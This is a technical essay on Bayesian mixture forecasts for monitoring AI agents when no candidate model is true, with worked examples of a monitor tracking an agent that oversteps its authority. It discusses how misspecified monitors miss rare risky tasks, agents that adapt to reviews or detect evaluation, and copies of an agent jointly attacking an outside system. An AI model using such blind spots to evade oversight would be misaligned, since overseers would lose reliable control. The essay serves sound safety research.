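# Predicting and monitoring AI systems with mixtures of models when none of the models is true

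## Mixture forecasts and the missing true model

A mixture forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities that several models give to the next observation. The forecaster shifts weight towards the models that have predicted well. Statisticians call the standard version Bayesian model averaging. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, recalls an old example, Laplace's question of how probable a sunrise is tomorrow if the sun has risen every day for five thousand years. Laplace's answer, (k+1)/(n+2) after k sunrises in n days, amounts to averaging over every possible constant chance of a sunrise. Ryabko adds that this assumes sunrises on different days are independent, which is obviously wrong, and that forecasters still choose models like this largely because they are easy to use.

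People who supervise AI systems want probabilities for what a system will do next, but they seldom have a single model of it that they trust, so it is natural to average several. However, the best-known guarantees for such averages assume that one of the models is exactly the process that generates the data, which is rarely true for a trained AI system.

### A monitor with three candidates

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a series of tasks, and after each task a monitor logs whether the agent exceeded its authority, for example by changing files it had no permission to change. The monitor uses three candidate models. A candidate model, or hypothesis, is any rule that assigns a probability to the next observation based on the previous ones. Here, the three models put the chance of a violation on every task at 1%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Together they form the model class. Before seeing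 any data, the monitor gives each model the same prior weight, 1/3.

None of the three models is right. The agent oversteps on 2% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and a random 20% of tasks are long, so it oversteps on 7.6% of tasks overall. The monitor does not have this information.

For the first task, the mixture forecast of a violation is the plain average of 1%, 10% and 50%, or 20.3%. If the task then passes without a violation, the monitor applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to no violation, then divides each result by their total so that the weights again sum to 1.

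| Candidate | Prior weight | Probability of "no violation" | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.333 | 0.99 | 0.330 | 0.414 |
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.209 |

The products sum to 0.797, the mixture's probability of a clean first task. The forecast for the second task is 0.414 × 1% + 0.377 × 10% + 0.209 × 50%, or 14.6%. A violation on the first task would have changed the weights to 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820 and raised the forecast to 42.6%.

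A forecast's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats. On the clean first task, the log loss is 0.01 nats for the 1% candidate, 0.69 for the 50% candidate and 0.23 for the mixture. On a violation, the 1% candidate's log loss would have been 4.61, because log loss is high when a forecast treats something as nearly impossible and it then happens.

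The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns this score into a distance from the truth. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with a distribution Q when another distribution P generates the data:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over the possible outcomes x.

The 10% candidate is the best. It loses 0.0035 nats per task relative to forecasting the overall rate of 7.6%, while the 1% candidate loses 0.090 and the 50% candidate loses 0.424. Relative to a forecaster who can see how long each task is and knows both true rates, the 10% candidate loses 0.072 nats per task. Of that, 0.068 comes from ignoring length, and the rest comes from forecasting 10% instead of 7.6%.

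### What holds when one candidate is true

The classical theory starts from realizability, the assumption that the true process is in the model class with positive prior weight. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a compact version, which begins with whole sequences of outcomes. To find the mixture's probability for a sequence, multiply each candidate's probability for it by that candidate's prior weight and add up the results. (Updating task by task with Bayes' rule gives the same number.) None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Writing M for the mixture, pᵢ for candidate i and wᵢ for its prior weight:

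M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ wᵢ · pᵢ(x₁…xₙ)

This is the dominance inequality, and almost everything else follows from it. Minus the logarithm of a sequence's probability is the total log loss on that sequence, so taking logarithms gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of candidate i + ln(1/wᵢ).

Nothing so far requires candidate i to be true, so guarantees about regret (the forecaster's total loss minus the best candidate's total loss in hindsight) can hold without assuming realizability.

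If candidate i is the true process, we can average both sides over the sequences it generates. The difference between the two losses then becomes the KL divergence between the truth and the mixture over all n tasks, which is the sum of the expected divergences on the individual tasks. So the mixture's total expected log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/wᵢ), however large n is.

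For a weight of 1/3, that bound is 1.10 nats. If the agent did overstep on 10% of all tasks, long or short, the monitor's expected extra loss from not knowing the true model would be at most 1.10 nats, whether over the first hundred tasks or the first million. If the true candidate started with a weight of one in a million, the bound would still be only 13.8 nats.

Hutter shows that the expected sum of squared gaps between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, over all tasks and both outcomes, also stays below ln(1/wᵢ). Because this total is bounded, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. A gap of five percentage points on one task contributes 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, so the monitor's predictions will be off by more than five points on at most 220 tasks in expectation, however long the run. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) instead derives convergence from a 1962 theorem of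 Blackwell and Dubins, which requires only that every event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under the mixture.

The cap holds on average, so an unlucky run can exceed it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that a very unlikely sequence may move the mixture's predictions much further from the truth than one would expect. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a crude correction, in which the total divergence stays below ln(1/w)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this raises the monitor's cap from 1.10 nats to 22. The paper also proves a tighter bound.

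Misspecification, the failure of realizability, means that no candidate is the true process. Hutter describes two mild forms that leave the theory nearly intact. In one, a candidate is drawn at random at the start and generates the whole sequence. In the other, some candidate's total KL divergence from the truth never exceeds a constant c, and the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c. The monitor fits neither case. Even on the logged outcomes alone, its best candidate's total divergence from the truth grows by 0.0035 nats per task, reaching 3.5 nats after a thousand tasks and 35 after ten thousand, and it keeps growing without bound.

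### Closed, complete and open problems

Statisticians have names for the ways in which a class can relate to the truth. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, credits them to a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith, and Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, state them as follows (M stands for the set of candidates):

- M-closed: the forecaster believes that one candidate covers the true process, without knowing which.
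- M-complete: the forecaster can conceive of the true process but cannot include it among the candidates, because it is too complex or impractical.
- M-open: the forecaster cannot conceive of the true process, and so cannot include it.

The distinction between M-complete and M-open problems is not sharp, as Zulj and colleagues acknowledge. Yao calls a problem M-open if the analyst lacks the time or expertise to write down the true process. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, use a much stricter definition, requiring that no stochastic process generates the data. They class protein synthesis as M-complete, since one may believe that a model exists without being able to write it down, and suggest predicting the next great work of literature as a possible M-open problem. They also concede that two reasonable people may classify the same data differently.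 Simulation studies use the term more loosely. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) labels a test M-open when only the true parameter values are missing from the candidate list, and acknowledges that M-complete would also fit.

In an M-complete problem there is a true distribution, so the KL divergence from it exists even if nobody can compute it, and a statement like "the 10% candidate is closest" is meaningful. In an M-open problem in Clarke and Chanda's sense, there is no true distribution, so the statement is meaningless and a forecaster can only compare losses on the outcomes that occurred. Clarke and Yao (2023) warn against confusing the classes in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*. Treating an M-complete problem as M-closed will often produce a biased predictor built on a wrong model, and treating an M-open problem as M-complete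 may mean trying to approximate a true distribution that doesn't exist.

The monitor's problem is M-complete for anyone who knows how the example works, since the true model can be stated in one sentence. A real agent is harder to classify. Its parameters are fully recorded, but whether it oversteps on the next task also depends on which tasks arrive and who sends them, and nobody has a distribution for that. M-complete seems a fair label for a fixed model on a fixed set of test questions, but M-open is safer when the same model is in use.

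Outside the closed case, the meaning of a prior weight of 1/3 is also unclear. It cannot be the probability that the candidate is true if the monitor is sure that it is false. Zulj and colleagues report Clyde and Iversen's view that such priors are then unreasonable. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges the "perceived logical tension" but uses priors anyway. A better answer, and I think the natural one for a monitor, comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about. It is to treat the candidates as experts and the weights as how far one trusts each of them, which is all the dominance inequality requires.

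### Why AI systems usually fall outside the class

Most AI systems are too complex for a list of candidate models to include the true one. Yao calls it "nearly impossible" in ordinary statistical practice to list candidates that encompass the true process, and an agent built on a large language model is much harder to model, because its next action depends on billions of parameters and on everything in its input. One response is to enlarge the class of candidates until it must contain the truth. Hutter considers the class of all computable distributions and argues that, for a class so large, realizability (the assumption that the class contains the truth) is hardly a constraint. However, Sterkenburg explains that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, so a mixture that did could not be run on any computer.

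Candidates also leave out context. The monitor's three rules don't account for task length, and a real log will omit things that matter as much. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then asked it test questions. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as that share grew. A forecaster who had fitted candidates to the answers given with reasoning on would have been badly wrong about those given with reasoning off. Kaplan induced the change on purpose, in two small open models, so the experiment shows that a setting can hide a change this large, but not how often that happens.

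Providers also update models without changing their names, as Kaplan notes, and businesses fine-tune them for their own purposes. He cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A candidate with a constant rate cannot describe a system that changes like this. Even if 2% and 30% are exactly right for this month's agent, they may be wrong next month.

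The last difficulty arises only with systems that can react to the forecaster. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that learns what a predictor expects of it and does the opposite, so the predictor must either be inaccurate or hide its prediction from the agent. Hilary Putnam used the same idea in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each outcome is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor's log loss is then at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step, which is no better than tossing a coin. The sequence is also computable, because a program with a copy of the predictor can generate it.

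Realizability, the assumption that one of the candidate models is true, is harder to satisfy when the forecaster and the agent model each other, because a true candidate then has to contain the forecaster as well. This is a problem even if deployed agents don't model their forecasters deliberately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict one another. It assumes realizability, which game theorists call a grain of truth, and describes the assumption as "a very powerful one".

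In a milder, everyday version of the problem, a model that can tell it is being evaluated may behave differently from how it would in use, making the measurement unreliable. This concern motivates *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests. How much models change their behaviour in this way is not settled. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. The most test-like of his own questions also showed no less drift than the rest, though he does not rule out the effect.

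### Three things to want from a mixture

Losing the true candidate does not do equal damage to everything a monitor might want.

Average prediction suffers least from the lack of a true model. *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings* (Le and Clarke, 2017) remarks that where no true model is conceivable, people commonly back off from modelling and seek only good prediction. That is reasonable, because the mixture's total loss still exceeds each candidate's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that candidate's prior weight. If one candidate predicts tolerably, so will the mixture. The 10% candidate does, since it loses only 0.0035 nats per task more than a forecaster who knows the overall rate.

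Identifying the true model is a different goal from predicting well, and Yao distinguishes the two by their scoring rules. A score of 1 for naming the true model and 0 for anything else favours the candidate with the largest posterior probability, whereas log loss favours the combination that predicts best. If no candidate is true, no choice can score 1. *Embedded Agency* lists what may go wrong without realizability: the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of hidden variables or causal structure can be bad. An investigator who concludes from the monitor's weights that the agent oversteps on one task in ten, whatever the task, has missed the cause and will probably fix the wrong thing.

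A safe bound on rare harm is the most demanding of the three, because average loss weights tasks by how often they occur, regardless of how much they matter. Over a thousand tasks, the 10% candidate predicts 100 violations and the true expectation is 76, so it looks cautious overall. But on the 200 long tasks, it predicts 20 violations and the true expectation is 60. A guardrail blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With this forecast and a threshold of 15%, it would let every long task through, although their true average risk is 30%, twice the threshold.

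## Choosing the candidate models

None of the monitor's three candidates (violation rates of 1%, 10% and 50%) distinguishes short tasks from long ones, and reweighting them can't fix this. The candidates limit how good a mixture can be, so choosing them deserves at least as much thought as weighting them. Game theorists have worked on this choice since the 1960s, and AI researchers took it up later, because an agent that plays or works with a stranger has to guess how the stranger will behave.

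### The type-based method

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call the usual approach the type-based method. A type is a candidate model that covers another agent's whole behaviour. The method has five steps:

1. List some types. An expert can write them by hand, or a program can generate them from past data or from a description of the task.
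2. Give each type a prior weight.
3. After each observed action, update the weights by Bayes' rule.
4. Average the types' predictions, using those weights, to forecast the next action.
5. Choose the action of one's own that has the highest expected payoff under that forecast.

The monitor already does the first four. The fifth uses the formula

E(a) = Σ w(θ) · Σ π(b | θ) · Q(a, b),

where the outer sum runs over the types θ and the inner one over the other agent's possible actions b. Here w(θ) is the current weight of type θ, π(b | θ) is the probability that this type gives to b, and Q(a, b) is the immediate payoff plus the best payoff the planner can expect afterwards.

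Suppose a human review of a task counts as a loss of 1 and an unreviewed violation as a loss of 10. Looking one task ahead, the monitor should order a review whenever its forecast probability of a violation exceeds 10%. The forecast starts at 20.3%, so the monitor orders reviews. After three clean tasks in a row, the forecast falls to 8.0% and the monitor stops. The full method looks further ahead by working through a tree of possible futures, including how the monitor's weights would change along each branch, so it can favour an action for what it would reveal. The computation grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so in practice people cut it off after a few steps.

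The convergence that realizability guarantees also holds in this setting if the agent keeps to one type throughout. Albrecht and colleagues extend this result from Kalai and Lehrer (1993) to a wider class of games. The planner may still never learn which type it faces. In one of their examples, two types cooperate until the planner defects, and then switch to permanent retaliation with a probability per round of 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. Once the retaliation starts, both types predict the same actions, so no further evidence can separate them.

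### Experiments in which the truth was always on the list

To find out how much the prior matters, Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting it on 78 two-player games. In each game, both players repeatedly choose between two actions, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. The planner always received ten types, nine that a program had generated at random and the one its opponent was using. Some opponents followed a generated strategy for 100 rounds, and others learned from the planner's past moves over 10,000 rounds.

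The planner often identified its opponent within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. But the prior still changed the planner's long-run average payoff, because different priors led to different opening moves, the opponent adapted to those moves, and the two players settled into different patterns. Priors that favoured types against which the planner could earn a lot gave it consistently higher payoffs than equal weights did. A prior that almost ruled out a random half of the types made no consistent difference.

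The true type was always among the candidates in these experiments, so the weights could always shift toward it. The experiments therefore don't show which prior works best when all ten types are wrong, or how long a bad prior does harm in that case. Albrecht and colleagues explain that an optimistic prior does little harm because the planner soon learns the correct type and adjusts, but this explanation fails if there is no correct type to learn.

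The result also depends on an opponent that reacts. If a monitor only watches, giving a good candidate a small prior weight w adds at most ln(1/w) nats to the mixture's total log loss over the whole run, compared with using that candidate alone. The effect can again last longer if the forecasts are used to choose which tasks to review and the agent adapts to the reviews.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that Barrett and colleagues (2011) tested a type-based planner in a simulated pursuit game on a grid. The planner could do well without the other agents' true types, provided that its list held sufficiently similar ones. This is encouraging, but it depends on a similarity that a monitor's operator can't measure when the truth is unknown. As the survey points out, the weights also can't show that the whole list is wrong,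 because they only rank the types against each other.

### Two wrong candidates and a planner that keeps failing

A small example from Albrecht and colleagues shows how this happens. An agent alternates between two actions, L and R. One candidate predicts R every time, and the other predicts the repeating sequence L, R, R. The bottom row of the table below adds the weight on the first candidate, assuming that both start with equal weight and that each assigns 90% probability to the action it predicts.

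| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| "Always R" predicts | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| "L, R, R" predicts | L | R | R | L | R | R |
| Weight on "Always R" afterwards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each candidate is right on three steps out of six, and the pattern then repeats. Over six steps, each candidate loses 7.2 nats, and so does the mixture, while giving L and R equal probability at every step would lose only 4.2. The mixture does about as well as the best candidate, as guaranteed, but the best candidate does worse than chance. The weights swing between 10% and 50% forever, and half of the time they favour "L, R, R" by nine to one.

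The candidates' 90% confidence in their predictions matters too. In the original example the candidates are certain, so a single mistake reduces a candidate's weight to zero. By the third step both weights are zero, and Bayes' rule can't rescale them to sum to one.

Whether wrong candidates do harm depends on the planner's goal. If the goal is to match the agent's action once, a planner with the two candidates above succeeds by the second step at the latest, since both correctly predict R there. But a planner whose only candidate predicts R, L, R, L fails every time, because the agent plays L, R, L, R. It still expects to succeed each time, because rescaling restores its only candidate's weight to 1 after each failure.

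Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types critical if it can lead the planner into a set of situations that it will never leave, where the planner believes it is choosing the right action to complete the task but only a different action would complete it.

A monitor could fail in the same way. Suppose it can review 200 of every thousand tasks, and its only candidate model has the pattern backwards, predicting violations on 30% of short tasks and 2% of long ones. It would review only short tasks and catch about 4 of the 76 violations. Reviewing the same number of long tasks would catch about 60.

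As a remedy, Albrecht and colleagues propose adding a learner to the list, a candidate that fits itself to the agent's observed behaviour. If the learner is guaranteed to find the correct behaviour eventually, its predictions improve, the weights shift towards it, and the planner escapes.

Laplace's sunrise rule is a suitable learner for the monitor when applied to violations with separate counts for short and long tasks. After a thousand typical tasks, it would estimate violation rates of 2.1% for short tasks and 30.2% for long ones. Its expected loss over those tasks is about 6 nats more than that of a forecaster who knew both rates from the start. The 10% candidate's expected loss is about 72 nats more than that forecaster's, and the learner overtakes this candidate within about fifty tasks.

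A learner that ignores length does far worse. It would converge on 7.6% for every task, and after a thousand tasks its total loss would almost equal that of the fixed 10% candidate. So the remedy works only if the learner uses the right factors. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when nobody knows which factors drive an agent's decisions. They describe a partial solution by Jensen and colleagues (2005), which learns action frequencies for every subset of the most recent observations and uses the subset that gives the most definite prediction, but this method can't find a factor that is missing from the log.

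### Lists written by language models

People run out of ideas for candidate models, so several recent projects ask a language model for them. The most developed is ROTE, which Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. A language model reads a record of what an agent has seen and done, and writes many short Python programs that might explain it. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. Each program gives most of its probability to a single action and spreads a little over the others, so one mistake can't eliminate it. The forecast is a weighted average of the leading programs. A refinement replaces weak programs with new ones along the way, which helped more when the initial list was short.

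Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of agent: ten hand-written programs that moved around a grid and carried coloured blocks, people who acted out the same ten behaviours, and language-model agents that did chores in a household simulator. For the language-model agents, ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools they would use next. In each setting it beat all the other methods, including a neural network trained to imitate the agents and a language model asked directly for the next action. Its accuracy was up to 50% higher. ROTE predicted the human players' moves as accurately as people did, although people were still better at anticipating goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

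In the scripted tests, ROTE's list of candidates may have included the true program. ROTE never received the ten hand-written programs, but a language model could easily have produced some of them on its own. For the human players and the household agents, a short Python program is very unlikely to be the true process, so ROTE's lead in those tests is decent evidence that a generated list can be useful without the truth. However, the main experiments don't compare a list that contains the true program with the same list after its removal, so we don't know how much leaving it out worsens the predictions.

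In one variation, Jha and colleagues required every candidate to be a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of internal states. This did not harm predictions for the scripted agents, which were finite-state machines. It made predictions significantly worse in the household simulator, where the agents were not.

Another way to generate candidates is to start from correct behaviour and introduce errors. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a language model to edit the lines of a program that solves a grid puzzle until the program reproduces a wrong answer from a person or an AI model. It also lists every possible single edit to 400 reference programs. A monitor's designer could similarly write down the rule that the agent should follow and list small ways to violate it.

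The wording of the prompt can also widen the list of candidate models. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a system for playing games against unfamiliar opponents, the language model's prompt includes the possibilities that the opponent always makes the same move, uses a complex strategy to counter the player, or does anything in between.

### Why a longer list does not end the problem

Solomonoff's mixture avoids the risk of a short list, in theory, by including all computable processes. It gives a process whose shortest description is K bits long a prior weight of 2^(−K). No computer can run this mixture, as the previous section explained. A program can only approximate its probabilities from below, ever more closely, with no way to determine how close it has come.

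Even with unlimited computing power, a supposedly universal class of models would leave out some agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the class consists of the processes that a program can approximate from below, which include the mixture itself. An ideal agent that plans with the mixture is outside the class, because planning is harder to compute than predicting. So when two such agents meet, each faces an agent that its own class of models doesn't include.

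Kalai and Lehrer's "grain of truth" condition for mutual prediction requires each agent to give positive weight to the way the other really behaves. A monitor can't guarantee this by adding the agent's current strategy to its list of candidate models. The addition changes the monitor's forecasts, and so which tasks it reviews. An agent that plans around reviews then has a new best strategy, which may not be on the list either, and adding that one can cause the same problem again. A stable solution needs a class of models that already contains the best responses of agents that reason with that class.

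*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, uses whole universes as its candidate models. Each universe is a program that generates an agent's actions and observations as a single sequence, so the agent predicts itself along with everything else. The programs may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Given a history, a possible next bit and a threshold, the oracle returns whether the mixture's probability for that bit exceeds the threshold. But the mixture averages over programs that consult this same oracle, so the mixture and the oracle's answers depend on each other. The paper's main technical result is a proof that a consistent set of answers exists.

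The proof has to handle paradoxes, which are easiest to see in an older construction by Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong. The oracle is consistent only if it gives each answer with equal probability, which makes the program's chance of printing 1 exactly one half. The newer oracle can also answer at random when a probability equals the threshold.

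With this oracle, the mixture's predictions converge to the truth in every universe in the class, including those that contain other agents using the same mixture. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each can ask the oracle only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Fallenstein's oracles avoid both restrictions, but when a program runs forever without an output, they distribute its leftover probability arbitrarily among the possible outputs.

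This shows that asking for a grain of truth is coherent, even with a very large class of models. It doesn't give someone monitoring a real system a usable list of candidates, because no computer can provide the oracle. A monitor and an agent from different companies also have no particular reason to share a prior.

### Agents that act together

A list of candidate models can describe each agent well and still predict a group badly. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, two agents each play A half of the time and B half of the time, but they never play the same action. A forecaster that keeps separate weights for each agent gets both individual rates right, but it then multiplies them and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, including the two that never happen.

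The error can be much larger when there are many agents. Suppose a company runs 1,200 copies of an agent at once, each meant to work alone, and the monitor's task is to estimate how many might join an attack on an outside system in the same run.

Two candidate models, with rates invented for illustration, could describe such a run. In the first, each agent joins an attack with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. In the second, nobody joins in five runs out of six, but in one out of six something triggers the whole group, and each agent joins with a probability of 60%.

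| | Independent agents | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent joins | 10% | 10% |
| Average number who join, out of 1,200 | 120 | 120 |
| Chance that 600 or more join | practically zero | about 1 in 6 |

A monitor that scored one agent per run could never tell these candidates apart, because both would forecast 10% every time. Raising the independent rate doesn't solve the problem. Even at a rate of 50%, the chance that 700 or more agents join in a single run is below one in 200 million. A rate of 58% would fit a run with 700 attackers, but it would predict about that many in every other run as well.

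Tracking every combination of behaviours is infeasible with three types and 1,200 agents. Separate weights for each agent require 3,600 numbers, while joint weights require 3 to the power of 1,200, a number with 573 digits. A candidate with a shared trigger is a compromise that takes little extra computation, since it adds only one hidden event per run.

Candidates that treat agents as choosing independently can still capture some coordination, since Albrecht and Stone note that such agents may react to each other's past actions if those actions are in the history. But a candidate that reads only each agent's own task log would miss any messages the agents exchange elsewhere. Agents may also act alike without communicating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of several AIs built on the same base model. If a company runs many copies of one model, at least one of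 its candidates should allow for the copies failing together.

### Weights, variety and a reserve

Prior weights don't need to be very precise. Halving a candidate's weight raises the guaranteed limit on the mixture's extra log loss relative to that candidate by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole run. Tiny or zero weights can cause problems, and so can equal weights on a list that has many more versions of some kinds of behaviour than of others. If the monitor added nine near-copies of its 1% candidate and weighted all twelve equally, its first forecast would fall from 20.3% to 5.8% without any new data. It is better to divide the weight among kinds of behaviour first, and then among the versions of each kind.

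The variety of the candidates matters more than their number. Albrecht and colleagues advise choosing types whose predictions overlap little, because similar types waste computation. The monitor loses 0.068 nats per task by ignoring task length, and adding one candidate that uses length can recover this loss, while adding more constant rates cannot. Some mixtures also accept candidates that predict only in some contexts, such as a model that covers only long tasks.

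The candidates should almost always include a learner. Giving it 10% of the total weight and scaling the others down raises the mixture's total loss by at most 0.11 nats over the whole run. The mixture's total loss can then exceed the learner's by at most 2.3 nats, however long the run and however bad the other candidates are.

Finally, some weight should go to behaviour that nobody has listed. The simplest way to do this is to add a candidate that spreads its probability evenly over everything the log can record. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that one uniformly random candidate is enough to keep a mixture from assigning zero probability to any possible history. In the L and R example, it would have kept the average loss close to that of a coin toss. Giving this candidate 5% of the weight adds at most about 0.05 nats to the mixture's total loss. The monitor's 50%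 candidate already serves this purpose for a log that records only "violation" or "no violation".

An even spread limits the damage from a surprise, but it doesn't describe the surprise or estimate its harm. One alternative is to leave part of the behaviour unspecified and forecast a range. Albrecht and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a type is correct at all, which we can't tell from the weights.

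If a learner that accounts for task length has 10% of the weight, then after a thousand typical tasks the monitor would forecast about 30% for a long task and 2% for a short one. It can distinguish the two only because the log records each task's length. When a list of candidate models keeps failing, recording another variable in the log may help more than adding another model.

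## What the weights do when every candidate is wrong

The monitor's three candidates (constant violation rates of 1%, 10% and 50%) are all false, but their weights still sum to 1. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the observations are independent, the posterior weight gathers on the set of candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. He called this set the asymptotic carrier.

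### Why the nearest candidate wins

For a short list of candidates, this follows from the law of large numbers. We can compare candidates i and j after n observations by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their weights:

log-odds = ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) + Σ ln( pᵢ(xₜ) / pⱼ(xₜ) ), summed over t = 1 to n.

Each observation adds one term to the sum. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution P, and each candidate makes the same forecast every time, the average term approaches its expected value, KL(P‖pⱼ) − KL(P‖pᵢ). If candidate i is closer to P, this value is positive, so the log-odds grow roughly in proportion to n and j's weight shrinks exponentially relative to i's. The prior weights add only a constant to the log-odds.

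The argument holds only if the nearest candidate has positive prior weight and a finite divergence from the truth. A candidate's divergence is infinite if the candidate gives zero probability to something that can happen.

Infinite classes need more care because the law of large numbers applies to each candidate separately, and among infinitely many poor candidates, some may always happen to fit the data so far. Berk's original theorem handled this with restrictions that Shalizi (2009) calls rather strong in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) added conditions under which the weight converges to a single point.

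Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger classes, such as all curves of a certain smoothness. They choose a distance εₙ that shrinks as n grows, and require roughly the following:

- The prior gives at least exp(−L·n·εₙ²) of its weight, for some constant L, to candidates whose divergence from the truth is within εₙ² of the minimum. This stops the best region from starting with too little weight.
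- At any distance beyond εₙ from the best candidate, at most exp(n·εₙ²) groups are enough to cover all the candidates there, and the data can distinguish each group from the best candidate. This limits how many chances the poor candidates get to fit well by luck.

The posterior weight beyond a constant multiple of εₙ then goes to zero. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a simpler proof. It also constructs examples in which the prior puts weight arbitrarily close to the best candidate in KL divergence, yet the posterior doesn't concentrate around that candidate when measured by a more ordinary distance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that regression can also go wrong in practice when the noise varies in size.

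Entries in real logs are rarely independent, since one task often affects the next. Shalizi's extension allows for this dependence if each candidate's average log loss, relative to the truth's, converges to a limit. Under some further conditions, the weight concentrates on the candidates with the lowest limit. In one of his examples, the process produces 1s only in blocks of even length, and each candidate predicts from a fixed number of recent outcomes. No candidate is right, because a forecaster may have to look back arbitrarily far to learn whether the current block's length is even so far. Shalizi also remarks that, when no candidate is true, conditions on the prior alone don't seem able to guarantee convergence. Whoever sets the prior therefore also needs to know something about the process.

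### The monitor after a hundred tasks

The monitor's log fits Berk's simplest case, because a random 20% of tasks are long, which gives each task an independent 7.6% chance of a violation. Each violation raises the log-odds of the 10% candidate over the 1% candidate by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and each clean task lowers them by 0.095. Over 100 tasks, the log-odds are expected to rise by 7.6 × 2.30 − 92.4 × 0.095, or about 8.7 nats. The divergences of 0.0035 and 0.090 give the same answer, because they differ by 0.087 nats per task.

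Log-odds of 8.7 mean odds of about 6,000 to 1. The 10% candidate's expected log-odds over the 50% candidate, whose divergence is 0.424, are about 42 nats. At these values, the 10% candidate holds 99.98% of the weight.

After 100 tasks, the expected log-odds are 8.7 nats with a standard deviation of 6.4, so a single run can differ a lot from the average. In about one run in twenty, the agent commits three or fewer violations in those 100 tasks, and the 1% candidate leads. After 1,000 tasks, the expected log-odds are 87 nats with a standard deviation of 20, and the 1% candidate almost never leads.

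The monitor is then almost certain of the 10% candidate, and it forecasts 10% for long tasks on which the true rate is 30%. The divergences for each kind of task show how this happens:

| Candidate | Short tasks (true rate 2%) | Long tasks (true rate 30%) | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.778 | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 0.595 | 0.082 | 0.493 |

On short tasks the 1% candidate is nearest to the truth, and on long tasks the 50% candidate is. The 10% candidate is nearest on neither, but it has the lowest average, so it takes all the weight. (These averages include the cost of ignoring length, which is the same for all three candidates and so doesn't affect the log-odds.)

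The problem gets worse as the dangerous tasks become rarer, because a candidate can be very close to the truth on average while being very far from it on those tasks. If only 5% of tasks were long, the overall violation rate would be 3.4% and the weight would gather on the 1% candidate. The monitor would then forecast 1% for long tasks, on which the agent still oversteps 30% of the time. The weight gathers on the 1% candidate whenever long tasks make up less than about 7% of the total.

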